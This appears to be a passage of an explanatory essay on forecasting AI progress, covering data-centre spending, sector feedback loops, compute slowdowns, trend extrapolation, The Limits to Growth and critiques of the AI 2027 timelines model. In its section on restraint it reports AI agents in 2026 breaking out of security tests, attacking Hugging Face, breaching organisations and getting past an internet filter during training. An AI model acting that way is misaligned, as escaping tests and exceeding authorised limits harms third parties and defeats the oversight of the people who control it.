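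Spending can also fall while revenue is still growing. Suppose every dollar of yearly revenue requires a dollar's worth of data centres, and each year companies build the extra data centres they will need the next year.

| Year | Revenue | Revenue expected next year | Spending on new data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| 4 | 600 | 750 | 150 |
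| 5 | 750 | 850 | 100 |

Spending halves between year 3 and year 5, even though revenue rises every year and every forecast is correct. This happens because spending follows the growth in revenue rather than its level. The companies that sell chips and build data centres would experience a slump.

Construction delays increase the risk of overshooting. In Hutchinson's delayed logistic equation, a population repeatedly overshoots its limit and falls back if its growth rate multiplied by the delay exceeds 1.57. Revenue that grows 4.5-fold a year has a continuous growth rate of about 1.5 per year, so a two-year delay makes the product about 3. The comparison is loose because companies, unlike the animals in such models, can forecast. But their forecasts would have to be very accurate, since revenue may grow twentyfold in those two years.

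PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* counts $230.4 billion of capital spending by the four companies and Oracle in the third quarter of 2026, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

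Customers, however, were not planning to cut back. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies, and none planned to reduce their AI budget. The survey ran from May to July, before share prices fell in the autumn, so it is better evidence that the product is useful than that the spending is safe.

### When sectors speed one another up

The economic loop also runs through other industries. Better AI can help engineers design chips, and better chips help train AI. Davidson and colleagues model such links as a network in working paper 35155 of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), published in April 2026. In their model, growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities exceeds 1.

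Take AI software and chips, with these invented values:

| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better | If both are 1% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software rises by | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Yearly gain in chips rises by | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Neither sector's growth would accelerate on its own, since 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1. But when both sectors are 1% better, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%, so the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. If both start out growing by 10% a year, each improves about a thousandfold in 50 years, by which time it is growing by 20% a year. Alone, software would have improved 21-fold and chips 16-fold, and both growth rates would be falling.

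Two sectors that would each fade alone accelerate together if the product of the links between them is larger than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Software falls short by 0.3 and chips by 0.4, which multiply to 0.12. The links multiply to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the pair accelerates. If better software helped chip research by only 0.2% instead of 0.5%, the links would multiply to 0.08, the eigenvalue would be 0.94 and growth would fade.

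Money can make up that difference because, in the model, higher economic output pays for more research in every sector. If this extra funding added 0.05 to each of the four entries, the eigenvalue would rise from 0.94 to 1.04.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

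The six-year figure depends on elasticities staying the same far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives one reason to doubt this. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. But if a project consists of ten week-long experiments, each dependent on the one before, no number of researchers can finish it in less than ten weeks. The article still forecasts that a technological explosion will follow from automation, so it mainly disputes the speed. The condition on the eigenvalue seems more useful than the simulated date because it shows which links to measure.

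### Where the 2026 growth rate would lead

After the first quarter of 2026, the four largest spenders planned about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The table projects their spending to 2030 at the same growth rate and compares it with US output, which is assumed to be $32 trillion in 2026 and to grow by 5% a year including inflation.

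| Year | Spending of the four companies | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 18% |

The companies also build abroad, so US output is only a reference for scale. All private investment in the United States, including housing, is about 18% of output today. Four years after reaching that share, the companies' spending would exceed the country's entire output.

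So the growth rate will almost certainly fall before 2030, unless AI has by then made the economy grow much faster. It may be falling already. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that spending will reach up to $1,163 billion in 2027, a rise of about 60%. The bank expects the spending to exceed the companies' cash by about $163 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds.

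If growth in spending fell from 77% to 60%, the companies would still add more dollars in 2027 than they added in 2026, so the fall would not by itself mean the end of the boom. But a forecaster who extends a trend in AI capability to 2030 usually assumes that the growth in computing power behind it will continue too. This table shows how much money that growth requires.

### Power, memory and building time

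Even a company with enough money may have to wait for data-centre capacity. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering that capacity, Fitzgerald reports.

Electricity is the largest worry. An AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, including its chips. At that price, spending $7.1 trillion in 2030 would pay for about 140 gigawatts of data centres, compared with the roughly 500 gigawatts the United States uses on average in total. Developers can build a data centre in a year or two, but makers of large gas turbines have sold their output years ahead, and a new long-distance power line can take a decade. Companies get round these delays by generating power on site and building in other countries.

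Memory is a narrower bottleneck. AI chips need a fast, stacked kind called high-bandwidth memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. It takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. A new memory plant takes several years to build. The makers also have reason to be careful about expanding, because they built too much in earlier booms and lost billions when prices collapsed in 2023.

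These shortages slow growth more than they limit its final level. Turbine and memory makers can expand, but more slowly than their customers would like. Meanwhile, shortages raise prices, so a 77% rise in spending buys less than 77% more computing power if chip performance stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy among the likely constraints on future computing power.

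### Time horizons if computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency in turn comes from experiments, which also need computing power:

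growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of computing power

Here γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, and r is the return to research. The 1 represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and the r term represents the better algorithms that experiments produce. If growth in computing power halves, both effects halve and the horizon grows half as fast, so a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

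The result depends on experiments being the only input to algorithmic progress. If r were 1 and algorithms improved regardless of computing power, halving the growth of computing power would slow the horizon's growth by only a quarter. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. If labour has a third of the weight in research, had been growing as fast as computing power and keeps its old growth rate, the horizon would grow at 58% of its old pace instead of 50%.

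They tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line across about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened a little at the top, but less so after they corrected for the amount of training data. They had to infer most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider the evidence decisive.

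The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

Progress since then has been faster than the model's starting trend of seven months per doubling, so its dates are probably too late. The faster progress also challenges the model's assumption that the horizon grows in strict proportion to computing power. Under that assumption, a shorter doubling time requires faster growth in computing power, but Epoch AI attributes the change in late 2024 to reasoning training. A new method can evidently speed up the trend without a matching rise in computing power. The model also leaves out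 any software loop that could sustain itself on a fixed number of chips. The delays are best read as estimates for a slowdown that neither a new method nor such a loop offsets.

### Does restraint grow with capability?

Companies and voters can also slow AI down on purpose. Their resistance acts as a stabilising loop only if it grows as AI becomes more capable. Suppose capability grows steadily whenever work continues, and each incident leads to a two-week pause. If there are always two incidents a year, pauses take up four weeks of each year, so growth is about 8% slower but capability never levels off.

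If incidents instead rise in proportion to capability, there are four a year when capability has doubled and 26 a year when it has reached 13 times its starting level, at which point pauses fill the whole year. The share of the year left for work is 1 − A/13, where A is capability relative to the start, so A follows the logistic equation with a ceiling of 13.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

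On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training. This time the company announced a pause in all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The second response was much broader than the first, as a stabilising loop would require. But two responses by one company, two months apart, can't establish a trend, and there have also been plenty of lapses. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after its largest training run resumed. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge in February to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it now makes exceptions when competitors are close behind. Its chief executive,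 Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown of the most advanced models, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) connects with the risks in the company's filing. Within weeks of that filing, Anthropic had taken more than $100 billion from investors who expect it to grow.

Growing capability therefore strengthens the reasons both for and against restraint. More capable systems can do more damage when they escape control, which gives companies a stronger reason to pause. They also earn more, so a company that falls behind a rival loses more revenue. Because companies learn from one another, a pause at one slows the industry less than it slows that company. A two-week pause lasts about an eighth of the time METR's horizon has recently taken to double. On the evidence of 2026, pauses are better treated as delays than as a limit on progress.

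Residents object to the buildings themselves, so local opposition grows with the number of data centres, regardless of what the models in them can do. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such campaigns, counted $64 billion of US projects that opponents had blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months.

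Those sums grew quickly, but much of the total came from delays, and a company that loses one site can look for another, as Microsoft did after Caledonia. So far there is little sign of an effect on national spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in July and had barely changed by October.

A state or national limit would be harder to avoid than a village's refusal. Khaleej Times describes the Democrats who won the November 2026 midterm elections as sceptical of data centres and says AI arguably contributed to their victory. That is one newspaper's interpretation of an election about many issues, and the new majority would still have to pass laws to impose a limit. Meanwhile, Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Tennessee data centres in 2027, more than three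 times its total planned investment for 2026.

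## Forecasting from a trend and forecasting from the loops behind it

Trend extrapolation forecasts AI progress by extending the curve of past measurements, which are the only data it needs. It leaves out factors that affect how fast AI improves, such as spending plans, research returns and local protests, and assumes that whatever produced the past trend will continue. A structural model represents the feedback loops behind the trend, so it can predict a change in the trend that past data don't show. It also has more possible sources of error, because its builders have to choose which loops to include and often guess how strong they are.

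### Tests on dozens of technologies

Statisticians test trend extrapolation by hindcasting, or forecasting later data from earlier data, as Epoch AI did for AI capability. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles, as it has for solar panels. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate.

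The two laws performed almost equally well because production also grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If production doubles every five years, a forecast that costs fall 20% with each doubling is the same as a forecast that they fall 4.4% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down, and using Wright's law then requires predicting production first. Nagy and colleagues' test used the actual production figures, which a forecaster would not have in advance.

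The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more elaborate rule, in which cost depends on both time and production. It fitted past data well, but it forecast so much worse than the simpler rules that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how forecast errors grow with distance. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. If a forecaster estimates the steady part from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

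τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from the shocks that accumulate along the way. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope, an error that grows with every further year. The two are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Here is the formula for a seven-year record, about the length of METR's time-horizon series:

| Years ahead | From shocks (τ) | From the slope (τ²/m) | Typical error, relative to one year ahead |
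|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 14 | 28 | 6.1 |

These errors are in the logarithm, so they correspond to multiplicative errors in the quantity itself. If the one-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.3, the seven-year forecast is off by a factor of 2.5 and the fourteen-year forecast by almost 5.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew the further ahead the forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. Beyond eleven years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 test that found the opposite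 bias, in which both experts and trend models underestimated how fast the costs of six energy technologies would fall.

This is a good record for such a simple method, but it probably overstates the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They judged improvement over all the years of data, including the years they then forecast, so they could have excluded a technology that improved early and got worse later.

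AI also lies outside the range of improvement rates they tested. Their fastest case, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months, whereas METR's horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which is a reason to expect larger forecast errors for AI.

### How far the age of a trend can take a forecast

When nobody understands a trend, a forecaster can fall back on the rule that Astral Codex Ten applied to AI. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). For a seven-year-old trend, the middle half of the distribution of its remaining life runs from two years and four months to 21 years, and the trend has a one in forty chance of ending within about two months. Because this range is so wide, quoting only the median of seven more years makes the rule sound far more informative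 than it is.

The rule fails when the forecaster knows something about the cause. The deer on the lichen island multiplied for 17 years, so the rule would have given them a 94% chance of at least one more year of growth. They ran out of food in the eighteenth year, which a forecaster who had measured the lichen could have predicted. The rule also fails for things that age, since a 90-year-old can't expect to live another 90 years.

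A subtler failure comes from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment. People tend to notice a fashion near its peak, when it has less time left than its age suggests.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, was the first famous attempt to forecast the world economy from its feedback loops. Their model, World3, built on Forrester's system dynamics and linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources.

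One of the book's examples shows why a large stock gives little protection against exponential growth. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years if use had stayed at its rate at the time. With use growing by 2.6% a year, they would have lasted only 95 years, and reserves five times as large would have lasted 154.

As resources become scarcer in the model's standard run, industry has to spend more and more of its output on extracting them, until it can no longer replace its worn-out machinery. Output collapses during the 21st century, and population follows. When Meadows and her colleagues doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

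In 1973, Nordhaus criticized the model in Forrester's *World Dynamics*, from which World3 had developed, for relying on hardly any data and leaving out technological progress and prices. When chromium becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less or switch to another metal, mining companies look for new deposits, and engineers have a reason to develop substitutes. These are balancing loops that counteract scarcity, and a model without them will predict a shortage too early or too severely. World3 had no explicit prices either, although Meadows and her colleagues tested runs that assumed better technology.

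World3 has matched later data better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data fit the standard run fairly well. Gaya Herrington found in 2021 that two other runs fit better. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. But the runs had only begun to separate by then. The data mostly reflect continued growth, which a plain exponential would also have predicted, so we can't yet tell from them whether the loops Nordhaus said were missing are strong enough to prevent the collapse.

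### One assumption in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its writers thought that date plausible and published models to support it, though for none of them was it their median estimate.

The simpler model extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes until AI becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do all of an AI company's programming faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. Forecaster Eli Lifland estimated that this would require a horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. They gave roughly 45% weight to a super-exponential version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

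If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. These times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

| Doublings | Increase in the horizon | Months, if each doubling takes 4 | Months, if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 4 | 4 |
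| 2 | 4-fold | 8 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 40 | 26.1 |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 80 | 35.1 |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 40 |

The date is very sensitive to the 10%. With 5% it would be 80 months away, and with 15% about 27. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10%.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the starting horizon has no effect on when infinity arrives. The pseudonymous critic, a computational physicist, reports that another user lowered the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder. titotal also fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's data almost equally well. By 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

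Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI research was moving about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the model's poor results when run backward to a programming error. Fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

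The group still defends super-exponential growth. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures a task's length by the time it takes people. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power and better algorithms, the curve must eventually bend upwards. The group also expects later doublings to be easier because long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. On the nanoseconds, it replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since doubling speed depends on how capable the AI already is.

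The reply about nanoseconds is sound, because the horizon and its doubling time are measured together and a forecaster can't change one without changing the other. The argument from infinity is weaker as support for a date, because it implies only that the curve bends at some point, and the bend could begin at one hour or at one year. Lifland's intuition is that doublings become substantially easier somewhere between weeks and months. Before checking what his answers would imply, he also estimated that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. With a first doubling of 4 months, the horizon would become infinite after 57 months at 7% and after 13 months at 30%. Lifland doesn't consider these estimates strong evidence.

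Even a defender of such modelling had doubts about this part. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes trying out the code with the probability of super-exponential growth set to about zero.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, it forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 forecast from the super-exponential version of the old model. About two of those years come from AI speeding up research less before it can do all the coding, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research. Including the computing power that experiments need adds about a year. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds another, and revised estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend, add the rest. The old model, like the one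 Nordhaus criticized, left out balancing forces, and adding them moved the date more than the new data did.

The shape of the curve still matters in the new model, and the assumed doubling time matters about as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that assuming a pure exponential pushes his forecast for full automation of coding back five years, to 2034. If he also assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the forecast becomes 2030.

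### The record so far

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in about March 2028. But the grade covers only the scenario's first months, before AI does much of the research, so it hardly tests the feedback loop that speeds up progress in the later months.

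If the time-horizon model starts from a 15-minute horizon in April 2025, the group's median for the first doubling is 4.5 months. Leaving out any speed-up from AI research, the model's 80% horizon in February 2026 would then be 70 minutes with exponential growth, or 78 minutes if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes, with an interval from 27 to 170, so the eight-minute difference is far too small to show which version is right. For April, the two versions give 95 and 115 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview scored about three hours. So far the model has not predicted overly fast growth, although METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

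Other forecasters have been too cautious about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is good evidence about forecasts of test scores but weaker evidence about forecasts of when general AI will arrive, because a system can exceed expectations on tests and still be unable to do most jobs.

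On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for the first general AI system moved from around 2031 in late 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. This doesn't contradict the institute's finding. The Metaculus question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if language models improve faster than expected. The median also tends to move later because forecasters have to discard dates that have passed. Nobody can score the forecast until the event happens or its date has passed.

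The same caution applies to older forecasts based on computing power. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good compared with what others were probably predicting then. But only Moravec's 2010 date has passed, and that prediction was wrong.

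People can also decide too soon which forecast was right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) claims that two models released on the same day as the University of Pennsylvania's S-curve preprint effectively debunked it. But one of them was Opus 4.6, and the measurement of its horizon was still too uncertain to rule out the S-curve.

### A forecast worked through

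A forecaster can use both methods, estimating a near-term range from the trend and using the loops to identify what could shift that range. One trend they could use is METR's 50% time horizon, which was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Forecasting from feedback loops starts with identifying them. AI helps to build better AI, and better AI earns money that buys more chips. The growing difficulty of finding improvements, shortages of power and memory, nervous investors and deliberate pauses all work against these loops.

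The next step is to decide which loop dominates. On Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate, the research loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, which leaves the economic loop as the main driver. This judgement could be wrong, since the highest estimates of algorithmic progress would make the research loop strong enough to do so.

Computing power is then the input that has to keep growing, and the large technology companies' spending has to grow with it. Growth in that spending is expected to slow from 77% to about 60% in 2027. If growth in computing power slowed in the same proportion, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about five months under the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

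The next two doublings, to 64 hours, would take eight months at the recent pace and 14 at the seven-month pace METR first reported, so the horizon would reach 64 hours between December 2026 and June 2027. METR's estimates can be off by a factor of two, which is a whole doubling, and allowing for that widens the range to between August 2026 and January 2028. The dispute over super-exponential growth has little effect on this range but would matter for a forecast of ten doublings. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, two doublings would finish less than two weeks sooner than at a steady pace, while ten would take 26 months instead of 40.

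The last step is to write down which observations would change the forecast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for later ones. Anthropic earned about seven times as much in the first three quarters of 2026 as in all of 2025, while OpenAI's annualised revenue has grown between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold, depending on which report is right. On balance, these figures favour earlier dates. Kokotajlo also worried that METR would be unable to keep measuring its trend by 2027, and the horizons in this forecast are already too long for METR's current tasks to measure.

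The forecaster therefore needs another measure to check the result. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about four points per doubling, so two doublings should come with a rise of about eight points. If the large technology companies cut their spending plans for 2027, the later doublings should take longer, though data centres already under construction would delay the effect. If growth in computing power slowed sharply and the index still rose by 14 points a year, either a new method or the research loop would be contributing more than the forecaster assumed, and the forecaster should bring the later dates forward.
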